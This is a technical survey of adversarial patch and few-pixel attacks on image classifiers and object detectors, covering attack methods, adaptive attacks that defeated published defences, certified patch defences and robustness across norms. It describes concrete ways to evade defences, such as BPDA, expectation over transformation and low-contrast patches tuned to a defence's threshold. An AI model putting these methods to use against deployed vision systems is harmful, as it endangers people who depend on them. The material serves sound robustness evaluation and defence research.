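| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Patches in a fixed position | 36.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% | 97.0% | 14.4% | 6.1% |
| Patches in random positions | 49.0% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 96.6% | 88.7% | 83.6% |
| LOAP patches | 72.1% | 60.4% | 54.9% | 96.7% | 92.6% | 89.4% |

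An evaluator who always put the patch near the top left corner would conclude that the ordinary sign classifier is fairly robust, with 87.5% accuracy under attack. With random positions, accuracy falls to 4.6%. The random attack starts each of its 33 runs in a new position, so it is already a crude position search, and it causes most of the drop in accuracy. Moving the patch during a run lowers accuracy by a few more percentage points.

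The number of steps matters at least as much. The random-position attack left the CIFAR-10 model trained with randomly placed patches at 81.9% accuracy after 100 steps with three restarts, and at 42.8% after 1,000 steps. Accuracy was still falling, so even the second figure may be well above the model's true robust accuracy.

Position search is also not clearly worth the extra computation in training. On CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues trained another model with random positions and 50 attack steps instead of 25. It kept 64.3% accuracy under LOAP, compared with 54.9% for the model trained with LOAP, and its training attack took less computation. On the traffic signs, with the same number of forward passes, the less compute-intensive one-direction search did better than random positions. None of this patch training noticeably lowered accuracy on unaltered images, whereas training against norm-bounded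 attacks usually does.

### Two attacks that use only scores

Patch-RS is the patch version of Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues. It starts from a patch made of 1,000 overlapping squares of random size and colour. It then uses four of every five queries to test a change of colour and the fifth to test a change of position.

A position change shifts the patch by a random distance along each axis, up to a limit that starts at 168 pixels, three quarters of the image's width, and shrinks steadily to zero. A colour change repaints a random square inside the patch with one of the eight corner colours of the RGB cube. For a 20 × 20 patch, that square is about 13 pixels wide at first, about 3 after 500 queries and a single pixel after about 4,000. Near the end, the attack changes one colour channel of one pixel at a time.

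TPA (texture-based patch attack) cuts its patches from ready-made textures instead of designing the colours pixel by pixel. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) prepared a dictionary of 30 textures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They clustered statistics of a VGG-19 network's internal activations on the training images, then generated one texture to match each cluster centre. To attack an image, a small network trained by reinforcement learning picks the patch's position, a texture, and the part of that texture to cut out. Its reward depends on the classifier's scores. If the first patch fails, a second agent adds another to the altered image, and so on up to a limit.

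Croce and colleagues compared these attacks on the same two ImageNet networks as in their few-pixel tests. Untargeted attacks could use one 20 × 20 patch, and those without gradients could make up to 10,000 queries. For targeted attacks, the limits were one 40 × 40 patch and 50,000 queries. The table shows success rates.

| Attack | Uses | VGG, untargeted | ResNet, untargeted | VGG, targeted | ResNet, targeted |
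|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA | scores | 46.1% | 49.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| LOAP, estimated gradients | scores | 55.1% | 40.6% | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Sparse-RS with Square Attack colours | scores | 85.6% | 78.5% | 70.9% | 53.7% |
| Patch-RS | scores | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| LOAP | gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

TPA did better in its original test, where Yang and colleagues used up to eight patches, each covering 2% of the image, and reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3% with an average of 983 queries. Those patches covered 3.1% of the image in total on average, so one or two were usually enough. A 20 × 20 patch covers only 0.8%, and this smaller size probably hurt TPA more than the limit of one patch did. The limit matters more for targeted attacks, because TPA succeeded on nearly every image with 4% patches but covered about 10% of the image, which takes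 two to three patches.

### Why gradients lead for patches

Sparse-RS beat the gradient attack PGD0 by 11 to 15 points on the same networks when changing 50 scattered pixels. For patches, however, the gradient attack LOAP beat Patch-RS, narrowly on ResNet in the untargeted test and by 27 and 39 points in the targeted tests. LOAP's advantage doesn't come from using more computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, its 1,000 steps take 7,000 passes per image, fewer than the 10,000 available to Patch-RS in the untargeted test.

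One possible explanation, which Croce and colleagues did not test, is that a patch leaves little of the discrete choice that makes gradient attacks fail on scattered pixels. Once the position is fixed, the permitted images form a box of 1,200 colour values. PGD handles this kind of constraint well, as it does under L∞, because its small steps add up and projection does not undo them. The position is still a discrete choice, but neighbouring positions overlap almost completely, so a patch that works in one place tends to be a decent starting point a few pixels away.

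Some of the results fit this account. Giving Patch-RS four position changes for every colour change, instead of the reverse, lowered its success rate on VGG from 87.8% to 82.4%, which suggests that the colours are harder to optimise. LOAP's success rate on VGG falls from 98.3% to 55.1% when it estimates gradients from scores instead of using true gradients, even though the estimates take only 11 queries per step and still allow about 900 steps. The version that estimates gradients also tests fewer directions when it moves the patch, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 43 points.

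These were ordinary networks with usable gradients. A defence that masks its gradients could easily put Patch-RS ahead again.

### Frames and universal patches

A frame has a fixed position, so the attack only has to optimise its content. A frame two pixels wide on an ImageNet image contains 1,776 pixels. Frame-RS, the version of random search for frames, repaints squares that only partly overlap the frame, because squares that fit inside it could be at most two pixels wide. Plain PGD on the frame's colours succeeded on every image. This is consistent with position being the hard part for gradient-based attacks, but the frame also has more than four times as many pixels as a 20 × 20 patch, which may have made the attack easier.

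For universal patches, Croce and colleagues used squares of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, designed to make a network predict a chosen class wherever they are placed. Their search puts each candidate patch on 30 training images at random positions and adds up the losses. It draws new images and positions every 10,000 steps to keep the patch from overfitting. Running 100,000 steps takes 3 million runs of the classifier. The universal results below are averages over ten target classes, while the two-pixel frames are image-specific and untargeted.

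| Attack | Universal patch, VGG | Universal patch, ResNet | 2-pixel frame, VGG | 2-pixel frame, ResNet | Universal 6-pixel frame, VGG | Universal 6-pixel frame, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the other network | 3.3% | 0.0% | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, estimated gradients | 35.1% | 15.5% | 57.6% | 70.6% | 22.7% | 52.4% |
| Patch-RS or Frame-RS | 70.8% | 30.4% | 90.2% | 94.0% | 55.5% | 65.3% |
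| PGD on the same network | 99.6% | 94.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

A universal patch optimised with gradients on one network works on nearly any image for that network but almost never on the other network. An evaluator who borrows existing patches may therefore be measuring how poorly they transfer. Success rates also vary widely between target classes, which the averages don't show. Patch-RS made ResNet classify images as a digital clock in 92.5% of cases and as a colobus monkey in none.

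Testing with universal patches can make a model look much safer than it is. Rao and colleagues computed universal patches for CIFAR-10 and tested them on their LOAP-trained model. For one target class, the error rate was 9.1%, barely above the model's 8.8% error rate with no patch. Image-specific LOAP patches raised the error rate to 45.1%.

### Several patches, or any other shape

LOAP compares a patch's position only with its neighbours. Sparse-PGD, the gradient attack by Zhong and Liu, gives every possible position its own running score, as it does for single pixels. For a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, that makes 784 scores. The attack selects the highest-scoring ones, up to the permitted number of patches, and turns them into a pixel mask:

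m = min(TConv(v, K), 1).

Here v is a grid with a 1 for each selected position, and K is a small stencil of the patch's shape. TConv is a transposed convolution, which places a copy of the stencil at each selected position and adds up the copies. Taking the minimum with 1 keeps the mask binary where copies overlap. For example, a patch two pixels wide has four possible positions in a row of five pixels. Selecting the first and last positions gives the mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Selecting the first two gives (1, 2, 1, 0, 0), which becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

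The attack updates the scores by running the operation backwards, using an ordinary convolution to sum the gradient over all the pixels that a patch at each position would cover. It still updates the colours by signed gradient steps. Changing only the stencil lets it attack with stars, hearts, letters or whole rows, and a one-pixel stencil gives the original few-pixel attack.

The structured version of Sparse-AutoAttack has the same three members as the original. Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-RS to patterns by masking its patches. They also ran LOAP for comparison but left it out of the ensemble. The next table gives robust accuracy for three models: sTRADES, which they trained on CIFAR-10 against scattered pixels; a CIFAR-10 model trained against 5 × 5 patches; and a version of sAT trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

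| Model | Permitted change | Sparse-RS | LOAP | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES | 20 scattered pixels | 61.8% | – | 84.6% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES | two 3 × 3 patches | 65.5% | 60.0% | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| sTRADES | one 5 × 5 patch | 56.4% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Trained on 5 × 5 patches | one 5 × 5 patch | 72.9% | 73.1% | 56.0% | 55.9% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | 200 scattered pixels | 61.4% | – | 78.0% | 61.2% |
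| sAT, ImageNet-100 | two 10 × 10 patches | 27.8% | 10.8% | 10.6% | 10.0% |

On sTRADES, random search performs much better than Sparse-PGD for scattered pixels but much worse for patches. This supports the idea that gradients are less reliable for choosing which pixels to change than for choosing their colours.

The table also shows that the scattered-pixel scores are much too high. Two 3 × 3 patches change at most 18 pixels, so an attacker allowed 20 scattered pixels could apply the same changes. Such patches reduce the accuracy of sTRADES to 46.7%, so its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels can't be above that, yet the longest run of GRS, the gradient-guided random search, left 55.3%. The gap is larger on ImageNet-100, where two 10 × 10 patches change at most 200 pixels and reduce accuracy to 10.0%, while the ensemble with 200 scattered pixels left 61.2%. These comparisons assume that the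 rows describe the same networks, as their matching architectures and accuracies on unaltered images indicate.

The unstructured attacks could have found these patches but didn't. There are about 5 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image but only about 400,000 ways to place two 3 × 3 patches, and a search that swaps single pixels is unlikely to assemble a solid block. On ImageNet-100, even Sparse-RS did far better with patches than with scattered pixels, so the restriction helps the search. Patch attacks that fit within the pixel budget would take little compute and appear very useful as an addition to any few-pixel test.

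The structured ensemble can be weaker than LOAP, which it does not include. With one 14 × 14 patch, LOAP alone reduced the sAT model's accuracy to 10.2%, while the whole ensemble reduced it to 14.6%. On the patch-trained models, nearly all of the ensemble's strength comes from projected Sparse-PGD, so adding LOAP would give it a second strong gradient attack.

Zhong and Liu also limited how much each colour value could change inside the pattern, which produces a faint watermark. On an undefended ImageNet-100 network, a letter A covering 1,747 pixels reduced accuracy to 2.0% with changes of at most 8/255. A circle of 208 pixels reduced it to 44.2% at the same limit and to 8.8% at 64/255.

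Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse Patches Adversarial Attacks via Extrapolating Point-Wise Information*, place several patches by starting with a perturbation of the whole image and trimming it point by point until only the permitted number of patches remains. This chooses all the positions and contents together, whereas TPA fixes each patch before it adds the next. The same method handles scattered pixels, where it also outperformed earlier attacks.

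### Is there a standard patch test?

No suite of patch attacks is as widely accepted as AutoAttack is for norm-bounded attacks. Structured Sparse-AutoAttack comes closest in design for classifiers, but researchers still mostly assemble their own tests. For example, *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) uses AutoAttack for norm-bounded changes, partly because the suite is widely used, which allows comparison with earlier work. For patches and stickers, the paper chooses its own set of four attacks, simulates them digitally, and reports robust accuracy against the strongest.

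*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) introduces PatchMap, a benchmark that measures where a patch does most damage. It pastes ten ready-made patches on ImageNet images in many positions and records a ResNet-50's predictions. A 50 × 50 patch optimised to make classifiers predict "plate" fooled the network on 39% of images when placed at random, but at least one tested position worked on 84% of images. Choosing the position with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to objects, raised the success rate from 39% to 46% without access to the classifier.

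The first release of PatchMap contains about 100 million predictions, although Kimhi and colleagues call the benchmark spatially exhaustive. Covering all the positions, sizes and patches they list would require more than 10 billion. PatchMap also does not optimise a patch's colours for the image or model under test. Researchers can use it to compare ways of choosing a position, but high accuracy on it would not show that a classifier withstands patches.

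For object detectors, Zheng and colleagues released a dataset of 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch, made with 13 attacks on 11 detectors. The earlier patch datasets Apricot and GAP have only 1,011 and 9,266 images. Unlike AutoAttack, which runs afresh on every model, Zheng and colleagues' dataset contains universal patches made in advance against undefended detectors. They had to run separate attacks to test defences against an attacker who knows about them.

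Work from 2026 hasn't settled on either benchmark. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) searches for content and position together using only a detector's scores. Its table compares the new attack's results under its own protocol with figures that earlier papers published under theirs. *MRCert* (2026), which certifies classifiers against patches, uses a signed-gradient attack with 80 random starts of 150 steps each on 500 images per dataset. The search is substantial, but it follows the underlying network's gradients and ignores the non-differentiable step that the defence uses to recover a label.

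## What have hand-built attacks found in sparse and patch defences?

Many defences clean the image before the network classifies it. An attack that ignores this step only tests how well the cleaning removes perturbations made for a different model. A hand-built, or adaptive, attack takes the cleaning into account. Adaptive attacks removed most of the reported robustness of several sparse and patch defences, and often the attack used already existed.

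### Rebuilding the image from its frequencies

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) bases a defence against few-pixel changes on a property that JPEG compression also uses. The discrete cosine transform describes an image as a weighted sum of wave patterns, and in natural images a few large coefficients hold most of the information. But changing a single pixel alters nearly all the coefficients a little.

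The defence treats the input y as a clean image with few large coefficients plus a perturbation e that changes at most t pixels. It starts with both estimates at zero and repeats two updates:

1. Subtract the estimate of e from y, transform the result and keep its k largest coefficients. These describe the clean image.
2. Subtract the estimated clean image from y and keep the t largest remaining differences. These are the new estimate of e.

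A network trained on compressed images then classifies the reconstruction. For MNIST digits, k was 40.

Bafna and colleagues proved that the reconstruction is close to the compressed original if t is small compared with n/k, where n is the number of pixels. The proof limits the distance between the two images, but the network may still misclassify the reconstruction. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it unclear how an attacker could exploit it because they considered the defence non-differentiable.

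The tests attacked the network without the correction step and then corrected the finished images. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack fooled the network on every MNIST image, and correction restored accuracy to 72.8%. Against JSMA, which picks pixels by their gradients, corrected accuracy was 93.5% with 15 changed pixels and 77.7% with 55. On ImageNet, an existing patch lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and a variant of the defence that locates patches raised it to 59.7%.

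In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) doubted the 55-pixel result before running any experiments, because earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently. They rewrote the correction step in software that computes derivatives automatically and found every part was already differentiable. They then ran the otherwise unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack on the correction step and the network together.

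The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended model, so the defence made no measurable difference. Tramèr and colleagues don't give an accuracy, but a median of 14.8 means that changing 15 or fewer pixels fools the model on about half of the images. They used the untargeted attack for speed, although targeting each wrong class in turn would have needed fewer pixels.

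### Smoothing and watermarking

Two early patch defences look for traces that a patch leaves in the image or in the network's gradients. Digital watermarking, by Hayes, computes how strongly each pixel affects the loss and masks regions where many pixels have a large effect. Local gradient smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues introduced in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. It darkens those areas by computing

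x · (1 − λg(x)),

where g(x) measures the local change in colour after normalisation and thresholding, and λ sets the strength of the effect.

Watermarking lowers accuracy even without an attack. In an unaltered image, the pixels that most affect the classification usually belong to the object itself, so the defence may mask pixels needed to classify it correctly. *Local Gradients Smoothing* reports a 22.8% loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

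Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, first reproduced most of the reported robustness on ImageNet with an ordinary gradient attack on the undefended network. They then included each defence in the attack. For watermarking, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence when computing the prediction but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. They used the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and often works well for a cleaning step because the cleaned image resembles the input.

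The attack on smoothing used the gradient computed through the defence itself. The thresholding isn't differentiable, but the multiplication passes on enough of the gradient for the attack to work. Naseer and colleagues had reported that smoothing resists BPDA, perhaps only because their approximation was poor.

| Defence | Attack includes the defence | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
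|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | no | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Smoothing | yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking | no | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking | yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

These are accuracies under attack. As in the original tests, the attacker could only place patches in the corners of the image, so an attacker free to choose the position could lower these accuracies further.

### Defences that find and remove the patch

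Newer defences often use a second network to find the patch. SAC trains a segmentation network to outline it, NAPGuard trains a detector to put a box around it, and PAD uses a large general-purpose segmentation model. Jedi looks for regions with unusually high entropy, meaning their pixel values are hard to predict. The defence then masks or repaints the region it found.

Zheng and colleagues first tested patch defences with patches made against undefended object detectors. Averaged over eleven detectors, average precision on people was 30.7% with no defence, 60.9% with SAC, 75.9% with NAPGuard and 76.1% with PAD. In a separate test with attacks designed for each defence, they found that SAC was easy to bypass but PAD remained relatively robust.

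They attribute PAD's result to the complexity of its segmentation model, which makes it hard to optimise an attack with gradients. The result is weak evidence of robustness, because gradient masking has the same effect. A search that uses only scores would avoid the problem, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so 10,000 queries would take about three and a half days for a single image.

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report results for attacks that account for the defence. They added several defences to a detector that already had adversarial training against small L∞ changes. For SAC and Jedi, the attack replaced the removal step with the identity function when computing gradients. For NAPGuard, it added a loss term for evading the patch detector. The table shows the detector's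 average precision on people.

| Added defence | No attack | Cardboard patch | T-shirt patch | Patterned clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% |
| SAC | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.0% | 26.1% |
| Jedi | 91.2% | 72.0% | 30.2% | 28.6% |
| Smoothing | 95.0% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 44.6% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 82.1% | 36.8% | 27.6% |
| ASD | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% |

Adding SAC to the adversarially trained detector does not change the results here, with or without the cardboard patch, which suggests that SAC's segmentation network rarely marked anything. NAPGuard helps a lot against the cardboard patch but not against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern, which has no separate patch to find.

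ASD (Adversarial Spectrum Defense), Zhang and colleagues' own method, uses wavelets to measure brightness differences between neighbouring pixels and between small neighbouring blocks, and blurs areas where these exceed a threshold. They tested it without adversarial training, first running a gradient attack through the complete defence. Average precision under this attack was 71.7%. They then designed an attack around ASD's threshold of 0.17. It keeps every colour value in the patch between 0.415 and 0.585, so the differences inside the patch are too small to trigger the blurring. This attack lowered average precision to 58.8%.

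With adversarial training, the same restriction made the attack weaker than the plain gradient attack, leaving 92.7% instead of 90.0%. Adding a loss term that penalises large wavelet differences worked best, leaving 88.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a patch which evades ASD must make small changes to the image, and that adversarial training handles such changes. However, their proof shows the converse, that small pixel changes produce small wavelet differences. A single-colour patch can differ greatly from what it covers and still have no variation inside it.

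ASD with adversarial training did worst, at 54.6%, against clothing limited to four camouflage colours, a limit that keeps the wavelet differences smaller. Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks on ASD but only one on each of the other defences, so an attack by other researchers would be a useful check.

Some patches evade removal without being designed for a particular defence. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) makes patches that are hard to see. The attack favours positions that matter to the classifier and have enough texture to hide changes. It starts from the original pixels and penalises visible differences. Several defences that look for conspicuous regions were ineffective against these patches.

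Natural-looking patches had a similar effect in the detector tests by Zheng and colleagues, although many of them are weaker attacks. With a patch made by the GNAP method, the detector's average precision was 73.5% both with and without SAC. With a more conspicuous patch, T-SEA, it was 36.6% without SAC and 48.8% with it, so T-SEA did more damage than GNAP even when SAC was used.

Training a defence on more kinds of patch can greatly improve its results on fixed patches. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their large dataset, its average precision against AdvCloak, a patch not in the training data, rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. But they did not remake the patch for the retrained defence.

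*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) measures the effect of re-optimising a patch against a defended model. It tests infrared vision-language models, which interpret infrared images with the help of a language model. A patch succeeded in 94.3% of cases with no defence and in 15.3% after adversarial training. Re-optimising the patch for the retrained model raised its success rate to 78.0%.

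### Randomness as a defence

DIFFender finds and repaints patches with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing random noise. *DIFFender* (2023) argues that this randomness makes the defence well suited to resisting attacks, and a longer follow-up, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), extends the argument to attacks designed for DIFFender. Zheng and colleagues found DIFFender less vulnerable to tailored attacks than NutNet, another generative defence, and they also credit the randomness. Bafna and colleagues had also suggested starting their reconstruction from random estimates to stop attackers from reverse-engineering it, but the version they tested was not random.

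Attackers have a standard answer, called expectation over transformation. They run the defence n times with different random choices r and average the gradients:

(1/n) · (∇f_r1(x) + ∇f_r2(x) + … + ∇f_rn(x)).

This average points towards changes that work for most random choices. It takes n times as much computation, which is a serious obstacle for a slow diffusion model, but needing more computation to attack a model doesn't prove that the model is robust.

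Tramèr and colleagues found an extreme case in a randomised generative classifier under L∞ attacks. It misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on each try, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. The researchers reduced its accuracy to below 5% by increasing the number of random samples from 10 to 100 during the attack and targeting the one part of the score that mattered.

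### Which breaks needed knowledge of the defence?

Tramèr and colleagues broke the Fourier defence with an existing L0 attack, and ordinary gradients through the defence were enough to break local gradient smoothing. In both cases, the original evaluators had attacked the wrong model. A generic attack would have exposed either defence if they had run it on the complete defence.

To attack watermarking, SAC and Jedi, researchers had to notice that a step in each defence blocks or distorts the gradient, then choose a replacement for that step. Random search exposed weaknesses in both the ABS digit classifier and the k-Winners-Take-All defence, and it might have worked on these three patch defences too, but none of the studies tried it on them.

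Attacking NAPGuard and ASD requires more knowledge of the defence. A gradient attack that only tries to fool the object detector gets no signal about how to evade NAPGuard's separate patch detector. For ASD, Zhang and colleagues report results for both generic and hand-built attacks. The plain gradient attack could have produced the low-contrast patches but didn't find them, so average precision was 13 points higher than under the hand-built attack. With adversarial training, the gap was only two points.

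Patches in the corners were enough to break smoothing and watermarking, so patch position explains none of these failures. Patch shape can matter, though. Zheng and colleagues found that robustness to irregular patches varies widely, partly because some defences assume that patches are rectangular.

None of these studies ran a fixed attack ensemble on the defences, so only the ASD result shows how much one would have missed. No standard ensemble for few-pixel or patch attacks existed in 2020. The patch version of Sparse-AutoAttack came later and tests classifiers, while many of the newer defences protect object detectors.

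Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and concluded from them that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The developers of nearly all those defences had already done some form of adaptive testing. The Fourier case supports a narrower claim, that the attack algorithm can be standard but a person still has to check that it targets the whole defence.

### Certified defences

Chiang and colleagues showed that smoothing and watermarking fail easily, then built the first certified patch defence. *PatchCleanser* (2021) also describes certified defences as a response to the failure of heuristic ones. A certificate holds even against patches designed with full knowledge of the defence.

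Chiang and colleagues use interval bounds. For each patch position, they let every colour value inside the patch range from 0 to 1 and keep all other values fixed. The method then computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a ranges from 0 to 1 and b is fixed at 0.5, its output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The image is safe if the final ranges guarantee that the correct class scores highest for every patch position. These ranges usually become too wide in deep networks, so the network needs special training, and the method scales poorly to large images.

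Other defences limit how much of the evidence a patch can affect. De-randomised smoothing takes a vote, like the ablation classifier for few-pixel changes, but its network classifies small regions of the image instead of random sets of pixels. For example, the regions might be vertical strips four pixels wide, with one starting at each of a CIFAR-10 image's 32 columns and wrapping around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips, so it can't change the answer if the winning class leads by more than 16 votes. Twenty scattered pixels could touch all 32 strips, which is why a certificate is much easier to obtain for patches.

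PatchGuard also uses small regions, but masks suspicious evidence before combining the rest. Both methods lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered images because the network never processes a large part of the image as a whole.

PatchCleanser works with an ordinary classifier that sees nearly the whole image. It uses a set of masks large enough that at least one of them completely covers any possible patch. The procedure, as *MRCert* describes it, is as follows:

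1. Classify the image without a mask and then with each mask.
2. If a mask changes the label, add every second mask in turn. Accept the new label if it stays the same throughout.
3. If no new label passes this test, keep the label from the unmasked image.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If a patch changes the prediction, the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, and adding a second mask can't change it. A wrong label under any other first mask can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of them covers the patch and restores the correct label. With 36 masks, checking all single masks and pairs takes 36 + 630 = 666 passes through the network.

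The table gives results on ImageNet. A square 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image, and one 16 pixels wide covers 0.5%. The rows for the first four defences come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *MRCert*.

| Defence | Patch size | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 2% | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| De-randomised smoothing | 2% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
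| PatchGuard | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| ViP | 2% | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCURE | 0.5% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |

*PatchCURE* (2023) lets users trade certified accuracy against speed and ordinary accuracy, so scoring lower than PatchCleanser doesn't make it a worse defence overall. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies a weaker property, that the correct label remains among the model's top few predictions. It reports certified accuracies between 29.9% and 57.3% even for patches 96 pixels wide, which cover 18% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels.

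Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for CertMask at a patch size of 2%, but their stated decision rule doesn't support such a guarantee. CertMask uses a single round of masks, with exactly six covering each possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the most common class.

This setting needs 1,176 masks by the paper's formula. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give the correct label, one other mask also does, and the attacker gets the same wrong label under the remaining 1,169. The correct label then appears seven times, so the rule returns the wrong one. PatchCleanser's second round of masks rules out this kind of failure.

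The certificates above guarantee recovery, meaning that the defence returns the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only a warning, so an attacker can still stop the system from giving an answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% certified detection accuracy for a vision transformer and 73.6% for a ResNet with 32-pixel patches, compared with 64.9% and 57.8% for the best earlier methods tested.

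All these guarantees depend on the assumed number and size of patches. They cover an irregular patch if it fits inside the permitted square, but they don't cover a second patch elsewhere unless the defence allows for it. *MRCert* reports that neither PatchCURE nor VOT, a method based on smoothing, could certify any image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or larger.

Researchers compute certified accuracy on clean test images, but a deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can recover the correct label for such an image but can't certify that label. If masking the patch changes the label, the image fails the agreement test that a certificate requires. MRCert uses up to four masks so that it can certify these images. With 16-pixel patches, it gave the correct label and a certificate for 35.1% of the ImageNet images that an attack had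 successfully altered. Its certified accuracy on clean images was 57.8%, about six percentage points below PatchCURE's.

Certificates also depend on how well the classifier handles masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained network, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of images, while accuracy under an actual patch attack was 72.8%. Training the network on masked images raised the certified share to 53.5% and accuracy under attack to 80.9%. For each network, the true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. The attack targeted the undefended network, so a patch designed for the complete defence could lower the accuracy under attack.

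## Does a high score under one norm carry over to the others?

A classifier trained to resist one kind of change often does badly against another. In the broadest test of this, Scionis and colleagues evaluated 30 published defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. They ran AutoAttack for the three norms it covers and built their own attack ensembles for all four, using 1,000 images for each model and norm.

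### CIFAR-10 scores at the usual radii

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for nine of the CIFAR-10 models. Rade et al. and Engstrom et al. each supplied one model trained for L∞ robustness and one for L2. The last two rows are Zhong and Liu's sAT and sTRADES.

| Model | Trained for | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | L∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
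| Rade and colleagues | L∞ | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| Rade and colleagues | L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | L∞ | 51.0% | 59.3% | 4.7% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | L2 | 29.6% | 70.3% | 26.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | L1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| Maini and colleagues | L1, L2 and L∞ | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| sAT | L0 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| sTRADES | L0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

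Robustness from L∞ training carries over well to L2 at these radii, but hardly at all to L1. Twelve of the 20 models had only L∞ training. One of them, by Stutz and colleagues, scores zero under all three norms. It relies on refusing to classify low-confidence inputs, which this test doesn't allow. The other eleven score 51.0% to 67.8% under L∞ and 58.4% to 71.1% under L2, but only 4.7% to 16.5% under L1.

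The L∞ score doesn't even show which of the eleven models is the least bad under L1. The model with the best L1 score, by Addepalli and colleagues, has the second-lowest L∞ score, 51.1%. The rank correlation between L∞ and L1 scores is about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between L∞ and L2 scores, it is about 0.7. Eleven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference between them is large.

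L2 training is a better all-round choice than L∞ training at these radii. Rade and colleagues' model scored 13.5 points lower under L∞ and 37.8 points higher under L1 when it was trained for L2 instead of L∞. Engstrom and colleagues' model lost about 21 points under L∞ and gained about the same under L1.

The L0-trained models have the most lopsided results. AutoAttack fooled sTRADES on every image with changes of at most 8/255. In training, the attacker could change up to 120 of the 1,024 pixels to any color, so training never included faint changes spread over the whole image.

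Models trained for robustness under other norms aren't reliably robust to changes in a few pixels either. When an attacker could change 20 pixels, Zhong and Liu measured robust accuracies of 5.3% to 6.7% for four L∞-trained models, 4.9% to 14.1% for four L2-trained models, and about 17% for two L1-trained models, compared with 61.7% for sTRADES. They suggest that L1 training helps more than L∞ or L2 training partly because the L1 norm is the tightest convex approximation to the number of changed entries.

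Even among sparse perturbations, robustness depends on their shape. One row of a CIFAR-10 image has 32 pixels, far fewer than the 120 changed pixels sTRADES was trained on. Projected Sparse-PGD still reduced its accuracy to 54.6% by changing a single row, while a model trained on single-row changes kept 77.3%.

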